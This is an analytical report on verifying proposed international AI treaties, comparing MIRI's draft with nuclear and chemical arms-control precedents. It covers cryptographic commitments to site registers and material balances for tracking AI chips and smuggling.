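Under the book's version, a majority of the council could send inspectors to a suspicious site. The November draft makes cheating easier by requiring consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The stated model for this rule is the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft instead relies heavily on the two countries' intelligence services, and the technical body must give them all the information it has. Those services might find a hidden data centre, but their government would have no guaranteed way to get inspectors inside.

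### Models that already exist

As of mid-2025, the drafters counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They include DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download the weights of either. MIRI's draft treats the use of such models as impossible to stop, so it allows them to run and restricts only further training, which can make an old model more capable. The limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of what DeepSeek-R1's original training took.

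As worded, the limit applies to each training run, not to a model's total training compute. A developer could therefore propose training one model in a series of runs just below the limit. Inspectors would notice this in advance at declared sites, because they must approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, but a clearer text would apply the limit to the runs' combined compute.

Articles X to XV cover inspections, disputes, enforcement, testing, amendments and withdrawal, and none of them contains a duty to delete weights either. A state that discovers an illegal training run must stop and report it, but may keep the half-trained model. The Executive Council's list of penalties is open-ended, so the Council could presumably order a state to delete the weights, but the treaty gives inspectors no procedure for checking that the state had done so. The draft can even add copies, because the technical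 body may ask for any model trained under its supervision.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) supports MIRI's view of published weights and, like Barnett, favours stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. The case for leaving existing models alone is weaker when companies have kept them private, because a company can delete its own copies, though proving to a rival government that it has done so is harder.

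The exemption also covers every model that exists when the treaty takes effect, however powerful. The largest were probably trained with more than a hundred times the treaty's compute limit. MIRI's drafters judged in August 2025 that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They acknowledge that a model already dangerous to run would call for more invasive controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention was stricter about existing stocks and made states destroy weapons that were decades old.

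Miotti's treaty obliges states to prohibit the "possession" of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for existing ones. A government that enforced this would have to make companies, universities and private individuals delete their copies. Yet the treaty doesn't provide for an inventory of models, a method of deletion or a certificate that deletion has taken place. Because so many copies of open models are in circulation, the ban would make offenders of many people, and inspectors would have no way of finding most of them.

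Al Ramiah and colleagues propose encrypting model weights during training so that only authorised chips could run the model. An oversight body would hold the keys. By withholding a key, it could keep a model unusable without anyone having to prove that the weights had been deleted, much as sealed custody would. The method needs new hardware, which might take one to five years to develop. It does not secure weights already in circulation or stop the laboratory that trained a model from misusing it internally.

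### Leaving the treaty

A state may withdraw from MIRI's draft treaty with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it must send all its covered clusters and equipment for making advanced chips out of the country, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. This is the only clause that would require a state in good standing to give up working hardware.

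The wording about extraordinary events comes from earlier treaties, but the drafters found no real precedent for making a departing state disarm. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. A government that has decided its survival depends on AI also seems unlikely to spend its last year in the treaty dismantling its data centres. MIRI cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons and kept building them under sanctions. The draft relies on the threat of force, since a state that leaves and works towards superintelligence remains a legitimate target under Article XII. The drafters also mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

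Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Miotti's treaty would set the period at six months.

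MIRI's proposal guards against a state leaving the treaty, while Finke's guards against an outsider overtaking the members. Finke also argues that states are more likely to cheat on a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. That is a problem for MIRI's clause, because a government that expects to lose its chips when it gives notice of withdrawal has a reason to hide some beforehand.

A state that cooperated fully could still keep its models. During the notice period, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to deploy AI systems above the treaty's limits. But it has to give up only clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and a smaller cluster can run a large model. For the certification to be accurate, inspectors would also have to find and remove the model weights.

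### Which treaties the clauses come from

MIRI's drafters list historical precedents for most articles. Besides the Chemical Weapons Convention, these include START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces; the 1987 INF treaty, which banned the two countries' medium-range missiles; and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets.

| Clause in MIRI's draft | From the Chemical Weapons Convention | From other treaties and bodies |
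|---|---|---|
| Limits on training (IV) | None | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests; ship and warhead limits |
| Registers, consolidation and supervised destruction (V) | Declaration and inspection of 97 production plants, most of which states have destroyed | Ship inventories (naval treaty); site coordinates and diagrams, on-site inspections (START I) |
| Production and transfers (VI) | Bans on transferring weapons; controls on ingredients | Monitoring at factory gates (INF); nuclear export controls |
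| Verifying chip use (VII) | None | Gate monitoring (INF); shared data from missile tests (START I); cameras and seals (IAEA) |
| Challenge inspections (X) | Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites | Similar inspections under INF and START I |
| Disputes and penalties (XI) | Requests for clarification; sanctions | None |
| Withdrawal (XV) | Unlimited duration; "extraordinary events" | One year's notice (Outer Space Treaty) |

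MIRI's draft borrows most from the Chemical Weapons Convention in its procedures for handling suspected violations and disputes, and it shortens some of the deadlines. A state has ten days to answer a request for clarification under the Convention and would have five under the draft. On destruction, MIRI cites the treatment of chemical weapons plants, not the destruction of the stockpiles.

The rules on registers and monitoring draw more on START I and the naval treaty. They suit the draft because they limited equipment that states could keep. Under START I, each side had to know how many missiles the other had and where they were, and MIRI wants the same for chips. A ban on possessing certain models would be closer to the Convention, but MIRI's draft does not contain one.

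### How far governments have gone

No government has accepted duties like these. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey from August 2026, the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers the risks of AI systems in general and imposes no obligations specific to general-purpose models. MIRI cites a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

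MIRI admits that there is currently no political will for its treaty and proposes working towards it in stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI, begin tracking chips at home and publish limited figures. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware that runs them and the location and capacity of their data centres, but not model weights. Binding limits and inspections would follow only after that.

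## Declaring computing sites without giving away secrets

The register of clusters that MIRI's draft requires would also be useful to a rival's military planners. Suppose an air force keeps 600 H100s at one of its bases. The register entry would give a rival the coordinates for a strike, and the rival's engineers could estimate from the number and wiring of the chips how large a model the air force could train there. For a commercial data centre, the entry would reveal the company's capacity, and a visiting inspector might learn who its customers are. The state could instead declare "about 600 chips in the northern region", which would reveal little, but inspectors would not know which building to visit.

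*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the downsides of its plan. It also treats some exposure as useful, because other states can more easily watch and disable chips that sit in a few known places, and that threat should discourage a breakout. A government that fears an unprovoked attack could see this as a reason not to declare its military clusters.

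### Confidentiality rules and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets partly through rules for staff. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need, and a state can mark anything it hands over as confidential. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. A state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Plans that inspectors need for only one plant can stay locked up at that plant.

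These rules protect declarations against theft, gossip and publication, but not against rival governments, because the Secretariat routinely sends each party's declarations to the others. States could accept this for chemical weapons because they were about to destroy them. It would be harder to accept for chips, since most of those declared would stay in use.

Inside a site, the Convention relies on managed access, which means that the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors see. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the procedure for visits to suspicious sites. Nobody on the team may come from the accusing or the accused state. The inspected state must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, and in the meantime the host and then the inspectors record the vehicles that leave.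 Before the team enters, the host can:

- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit laboratory tests to whether listed chemicals are present or absent;
- let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of showing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

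Much of this would work for counting chips. Inspectors could follow an agreed route past covered racks, open a random selection of cabinets and read the serial numbers. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A chemical plant can switch off its computers because inspectors don't need them, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors came to examine. The Convention also exempts people and private cars from searches when they leave the site. Someone could therefore carry out model weights on a disk in their pocket, whereas tonnes of mustard agent are too bulky to remove that way.

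For training runs that inspectors must approve, MIRI's draft lets the technical body's staff see code and data only under supervision, requires the site to log their access, and bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away. But the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, so these safeguards restrain individual inspectors more than the two governments. The draft also asks states to keep AI chips apart from other computers to make monitoring easier. This separation would give inspectors less reason to go near a ministry's unrelated computers.

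### What START kept secret, and from whom

START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange site coordinates and diagrams. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, coordinates of American facilities were normally unclassified, but the Soviet Union did not want the public to see its own. The two sides therefore put the coordinates and diagrams in a separate, confidential agreement. Under the US Department of State's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications*, they could publish many other treaty notices after three months, but never coordinates. They also published total numbers twice a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange*.

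So each side told its main enemy where its sites were but gave the public only totals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, takes this as evidence that states could also accept disclosing data centres. Nearly all states have revealed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

The comparison is convincing for the largest data centres, which MIRI's drafters expect intelligence agencies to know about already, but less so for a few hundred chips on an air base. The superpowers could also risk revealing their missile silos because they had submarines at sea, whose patrol positions they did not have to share. A state with all its AI chips in a few declared buildings has no hidden chips to fall back on.

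### Committing to a register without showing it

The problem is harder with North Korea. American verification plans asked it to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons at the outset, which would have given the United States a list of targets if talks collapsed. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) propose that the state fix the contents of its declaration at the start but reveal them one site at a time. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It works like a sealed envelope that the other side holds but cannot open, and the state can no longer change what is inside.

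The seal is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from a good hash, or to find two files with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts, over three trillion times the number of operations in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

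A state could commit to its chip register as follows:

1. It writes an entry for each site, with the location and the number and type of chips.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and keeps that number secret. Otherwise a rival could hash every plausible entry and look for a match.
3. It adds a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, which proves that it made the commitment after receiving that number.
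4. It hashes each entry and gives the hashes to the inspectors.
5. When the inspectors pick a site, it hands over that entry with its random numbers. They hash it and compare the result with what they were given.
6. They visit the site to see whether the entry is true.

An entry can also contain the hash of a second, more sensitive entry. The state might first reveal a building's address, then wait until just before the visit to reveal the serial numbers of the chips inside.

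### An example with eight sites

A list of eight hashes reveals that there are eight sites, but a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the hashes into one number. The state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps combining pairs this way until a single top hash is left.

A toy rule is enough to show the arithmetic. To combine two numbers, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the eight entries have already produced the hashes in the first row:

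| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Sites 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 27, 64, 39, 71, 58 |
| Pairs of sites | 60, 50, 77, 37 |
| Groups of four | 45, 5 |
| Top hash | 73 |

The state hands over only the number 73. Later the inspectors ask for site 6. The state gives them the entry for site 6 and three other hashes: 64 for site 5, 37 for sites 7 and 8, and 45 for sites 1 to 4. The inspectors then calculate:

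- the entry for site 6 hashes to 39;
- 64 and 39 combine to 77;
- 77 and 37 combine to 5;
- 45 and 5 combine to 73, which matches.

The inspectors have learned nothing about what is at the other seven sites. If the state had meanwhile changed the entry from 400 chips to 200, its hash would be 40 instead of 39. The top hash would then come out as 26, and the inspectors would know that someone had altered the entry. A cheat could easily defeat the toy rule, which has only 97 possible results, but not a 256-bit hash.

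A match shows that the entry is the one the state committed to, but inspectors still have to count the chips to check that the entry is true. If two of the eight entries are false and inspectors open three at random, they have a 64 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. If the state chooses the order, it can leave both false entries until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might insist on choosing the order.

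A match also does not show that the register is complete. If the state left out a ninth site, all eight entries would still lead to 73.

This second weakness has a partial remedy. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea and give each point its own place in the tree, even though they expect only 100 to 200 sites. Most places contain a commitment to "nothing here". If American satellites spot a suspicious building, the United States names the coordinates and North Korea opens only the commitment for that point. A declared site can be inspected in due course, but if North Korea had committed to "nothing here", it must accept a special inspection at once. The state has to decide what to hide before it knows what its rival has seen, which makes leaving out a site riskier.

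The grid suits missile bases better than small clusters. Each point covers about a square mile, and a square mile of city could contain thousands of rooms big enough for three servers, the number that brings a cluster under MIRI's rules. A chip register would need a much finer grid, and the rival would still need a reason to suspect a particular building.

### From warheads to chips

The idea comes from efforts to count nuclear warheads, which are smaller and easier to hide than the missiles that carry them. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences study suggested that the United States and Russia might one day disclose the location and history of every warhead. Such disclosure would have revealed a great deal. In 2005 the Academy's arms control committee proposed exchanging hashed declarations and opening them gradually.

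*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a later system that can also track changes. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. Each link depends on the one before, so a state cannot change the history without detection. Each update includes a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty. For example, the proof can show that a warhead did not go to a forbidden place, without revealing where it went. The design combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as at least one of them does. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

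A chip register would need something similar, since owners often move and replace chips. But the proofs are reliable only if the records behind them are accurate. Perry argues that a state has strong reasons to keep accurate records of its warheads, because false ones could lead it to lose track of a bomb. Losing track of a few hundred chips poses no comparable danger, so a government could keep a second, false set of records at less risk.

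Commitments also delay disclosure more than they prevent it. MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring at every declared site, so inspectors would soon need to know every address. A sealed register would be most useful while the United States and China are still negotiating and either might walk away.

### The cost of disclosure

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that attempts to protect secrets can make an AI agreement harder to reach. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check it, a monitor might want chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips are. The same data could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments to someone who also has satellite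 pictures and electricity data. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again later with better AI.

A government that fears spying will restrict what it shares. Its rival then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and opponents of the deal in the rival's country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley recalls the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

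Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment recorded and passed on. Nobody has shown that this works against a hostile government, and Daley expects it to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

The nuclear record is somewhat more encouraging. Baker recounts that inspections of civil nuclear programmes began with research reactors and expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before those of long-range ones. After Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that can grow, and developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the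 data on them.

These cases show that governments can escape Daley's cycle when they want an agreement enough. Daley assumes in the example that they do, but warns that they may not. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to give its rival any warning.

### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign a treaty in order to cheat. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce the rules at home and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent enforcement in China. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so in their view it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They argue that unscrupulous adversaries learned more about the regulated weapons from earlier treaties than the United States did. They consider verification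 close to impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory".

This last point is right about how people use a model, but a register of chips has a narrower purpose. Inspectors can count processors without knowing what users typed, and a limit on large training runs does not require them to tell legal briefs from phishing emails.

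The claim about who learns more is doubtful for site declarations. Under START, the Soviet Union wanted its site coordinates kept from the public, while most of the American ones were already unclassified. When both sides exchange the same kind of list, the more secretive state reveals more secrets, provided its list is honest.

Baker finds that earlier nuclear verification systems missed undeclared facilities, but the strongest ones have had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Detection may not be enough, though. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective to stop it. No register design can answer that objection, because it concerns how governments act on the evidence.

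Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud access without seeking their agreement. This would avoid giving a rival a list of American sites. But they also describe serious failures in the current controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the true destination of servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities have sought to use restricted chips through cloud services. Denial also depends on finding chips that their owners do not want found, and it gives inspectors no right to enter the buildings where those chips might be.

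## Checking chip declarations against production and shipment records

A treaty body can test whether a state's chip register is complete by drawing up a material balance, which compares the chips the state declares with those manufacturers made and shipped to it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach to searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to spot, and developers can increasingly split one training run among many small sites, but chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch.

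Whether the books are good enough depends on how many chips could go missing without anyone noticing, and on how few a cheat needs.

### From wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC prints the same processor on it dozens of times, cuts the wafer up and tests the pieces, which engineers call dies. At the most advanced factories 50 to 85 percent of the dies typically pass, according to Epoch AI, and large dies fail more often than small ones. This share is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts each good die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Even with a mature process, 1 to 5 percent of the packages fail. For a chip with a single die:

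finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 H100 dies on each. At a die yield of 70 percent it gets 420,000 good dies, and at a packaging yield of 97 percent these become 407,400 chips. If the true die yield is 75 percent but the factory reports 70, it actually gets 450,000 good dies and 436,500 chips. It can divert the extra 29,100 chips and its wafer account will still balance. At the speed MIRI assumes, 29,100 H100s working together would reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new models, in under ten hours.

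Outsiders would struggle to catch this from the wafer count alone, because yields are trade secrets and change as engineers improve the process. TSMC and the chip designers don't publish them, so Epoch AI has to estimate them from chip specifications and analysts' reports. A treaty body would need the factory's test records for each wafer.

Memory sales provide a cross-check. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 420,000 dies need 2.1 million stacks and 450,000 need 2.25 million. The extra 150,000 stacks would appear in the sales records of SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, which make nearly all of this memory. To hide the diverted chips, the factory would need either a secret store of memory or one of those companies to falsify its records as well.

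High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are also easier to monitor than wafers because AI chips use most of the supply. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) took about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 10 percent of its advanced wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that most of the other wafers go into products such as phones and computers. A batch of AI dies could go unnoticed among them. The notes to the treaty draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies recommend monitoring memory production, die fabrication and every later step up to server assembly. According to the notes, inspectors could tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

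Assemblers build finished chips into servers and ship these to a cloud company or a distributor, and the owner then installs them. The account has to allow for the time this takes. Epoch AI assumes that a die leaves the wafer line about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were in operation if installation lagged sales by three months. An inspector who counted only running chips would have found about a fifth of those sold missing, although most were in storage or in transit.

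Declarations also need to include unsold chips. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, many of which it hoped to sell in China. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the stockpile had about 3.5 percent as much computing power as all the AI chips the industry had ever sold, by Epoch AI's count.

### The balance for one country

With production and shipments on record, a treaty body can calculate a balance for each state every year:

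unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction − declared stock

A country that makes no chips might begin the year with 400,000 H100s, import 150,000, export 20,000 and destroy 10,000 under supervision. It should then have 520,000. If it declares 505,000, then 15,000 are unaccounted for.

The subtraction is only useful if the figures come from somebody other than the state under inspection.

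| Term | Independent record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Makers' past sales and customs files | Sales from before tracking began |
| Production | Wafer, memory and packaging ledgers of separate companies | Unrecorded yields; supply chains inside one country |
| Imports | The seller's shipping records; customs data of the exporting country | Smuggling and false labels |
| Exports | Customs data and inspections in the receiving country | Chips that never arrive |
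| Certified destruction | Certificates from supervised destruction | Chips scrapped before the treaty |
| Declared stock | Inspectors' counts and serial numbers | Undeclared sites |

Accountants should run this balance for each model of chip and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end, to judge how serious a gap is. Chip counts and computing capacity can change at different rates. Shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the account recorded only capacity, a state could hide the loss of one new chip by adding two or three old ones that had never been recorded.

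Customs data can expose a false import or export figure because two countries record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison worked because the smugglers were evading American rules, so Chinese customs officers had no reason to leave the servers out. If China were hiding chips from a treaty body, its customs service could stop recording them.

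A private company has already produced something close to a chip balance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, includes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, among its largest cases. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips since 2023, while NVIDIA's own catalogue of the company's sites listed servers with about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, since most of them seem to be newer models. Reporters suspect that these chips went to China, but nobody has proved it. Comparing the two totals cannot show whether the chips are in a warehouse, on a ship or in Shenzhen.

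### What nuclear inspectors do with a gap

The IAEA performs the same subtraction for uranium and plutonium and calls the result "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the result is almost never zero, because scales and laboratory tests have errors and some material sticks to the equipment. By 1994 the account at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, was about 70 kilograms short, largely because plutonium dust had built up inside the machinery.

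Inspectors therefore estimate how large a gap measurement errors alone would produce. They combine the expected errors of all the measurements (by adding their squares and taking the square root, if the errors are independent) to get a standard deviation for the balance. For a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the material that passes through.

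Suppose such a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year:

- One standard deviation is 80 kilograms.
- The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude a bomb.
- If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft, and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be about 3.3 standard deviations.
- That is 264 kilograms, or 33 times the amount for one bomb.

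A yearly balance alone would be too imprecise, so the agency also closes balances more often and uses cameras, seals and instruments inside the plant. Uranium and plutonium are also easier for inspectors to detect than chips because, as Baker points out, they are rare and emit radiation.

Chips have serial numbers, so once packaged they can be counted individually, and the acceptable gap between the records and the count is zero. The IAEA already distinguishes plants that handle loose material from those that handle countable items, such as a reactor whose fuel arrives in numbered assemblies. If a reactor operator received 200 assemblies and can show only 199, measurement error can't explain the missing one. A chip factory is more like a reprocessing plant, which handles loose material, because the number of chips it produces depends on its yield.

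Serial numbers also let inspectors compare lists instead of totals. Inspectors can then see which chips are missing and who last had them, and a state cannot count one chip twice by showing it at two sites. But someone could move a printed label to a different chip. A secret key built into the chip is harder to move, and the chip can use it to answer an inspector's challenge. Neither method helps inspectors detect a chip that the factory never recorded.

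### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Later that year it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, but it did not admit to the bombs until March 1993. No inspector had watched the country make its highly enriched uranium, so the agency had to work out years after production whether the inventory included all of it.

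The uranium came from a pilot plant near Pretoria that had run, with interruptions, from the late 1970s to 1990. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The plant concentrated part of this isotope in its product and left the rest in a much larger quantity of waste, called tails. The uranium-235 that went in should equal the total in the product, the tails and the known losses. Inspectors reconstructed each quantity from the plant's operating records, and at first the figures did not match.

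Small errors in measuring the tails can greatly change the result of such a calculation. If a plant has produced 900 tonnes of tails, an error of 0.01 percentage points in their average uranium-235 content changes the balance by 90 kilograms. The IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors and South African staff rechecked the records and the stored material. In 1993 the agency concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration, given the uncertainty of such old data, but it could not rule out a small discrepancy.

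South Africa made this possible by opening its archives and letting inspectors visit places it had not declared, and people who had run the plant were still there to explain the logs. A treaty body reconstructing past chip sales would start with better records, since NVIDIA invoiced its customers and the number of chips sold would not have to be estimated. But the invoices cover only the first sale, and a reluctant government could withhold its companies' information about later sales.

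### How many chips there are

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company. These figures almost certainly measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips, because the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. No fixed factor converts H100-equivalents into a chip count, because chips differ in capacity. NVIDIA's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, while the roughly 520,000 chips that the cloud company CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 were together equivalent to about 852,000 H100s.

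Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named corporate owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving roughly a million untraced.

Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips without inspecting them. It starts from NVIDIA's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. Roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of NVIDIA's chips belongs to owners for whom no full breakdown exists, including dozens of small cloud companies. A treaty body with the actual invoices would identify owners far more accurately.

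To draw up a national balance, it would also have to sort the chips by the country they are in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists them by company, and American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI has more recently estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

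The stock has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. If that pace held through 2026, companies bought more capacity that year than in all previous years combined.

The accounting would be demanding even with the older total. One percent of that total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running as a single cluster at the 990 trillion operations a second MIRI assumes for each, they would perform 1.98 × 10^20 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 84 minutes. At the more cautious figure of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would take about three and a half hours.

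A cheat would need far less than 1 percent. About 390 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so 390 is a reasonable counterpart to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Those 8 kilograms are one part in 1,000 of a year's throughput at the reprocessing plant above, while 390 H100s are one part in 52,000 of the world's chips at the end of 2025.

Public estimates are nowhere near that accurate. Most of Epoch AI's sales figures have an uncertainty range spanning a factor of roughly two. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total. Serial numbers would prevent such double counting, and they are the only practical way to make a count accurate to within hundreds of chips.

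### Where chips leave the books

Smuggling has little effect on the world total, since the manufacturer recorded the first sale. But it distorts the national balances, because some chips recorded as being in Singapore or Malaysia are actually in China.

Epoch AI estimates the scale of chip diversion in two ways. The first starts with the chips reported in criminal indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases. It guesses that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but the true share could be from 10 to 80 percent. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

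Epoch AI's combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for physical chips is 466,000. An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk was 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates are fairly close on the number of chips but differ more on computing capacity, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were recent models.

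The evidence from dealers is particularly rough. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

A complete Chinese declaration would have to list chips that the country's companies obtained in breach of American export controls, and the owners might fear losing them. The treaty would probably need some kind of amnesty. Without one, the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips would have a strong reason to hide them from the start.

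Chips resold in smaller batches are hard to track. A Chinese dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. If those 2,000 chips were H100s, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in six days. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so dealers may well have kept records, but only the Chinese government could force them to hand the records over.

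#### Old chips and scrap

Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and do not subtract chips that owners have thrown away. These omissions hardly affect the total because sales have grown so fast, but they matter more to an inspector. NVIDIA sold about 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024. If their owners claimed, before the treaty took effect, that 2 percent (54,000 chips) had broken and been scrapped, nobody could check the claim without the remains or a recycler's receipt.

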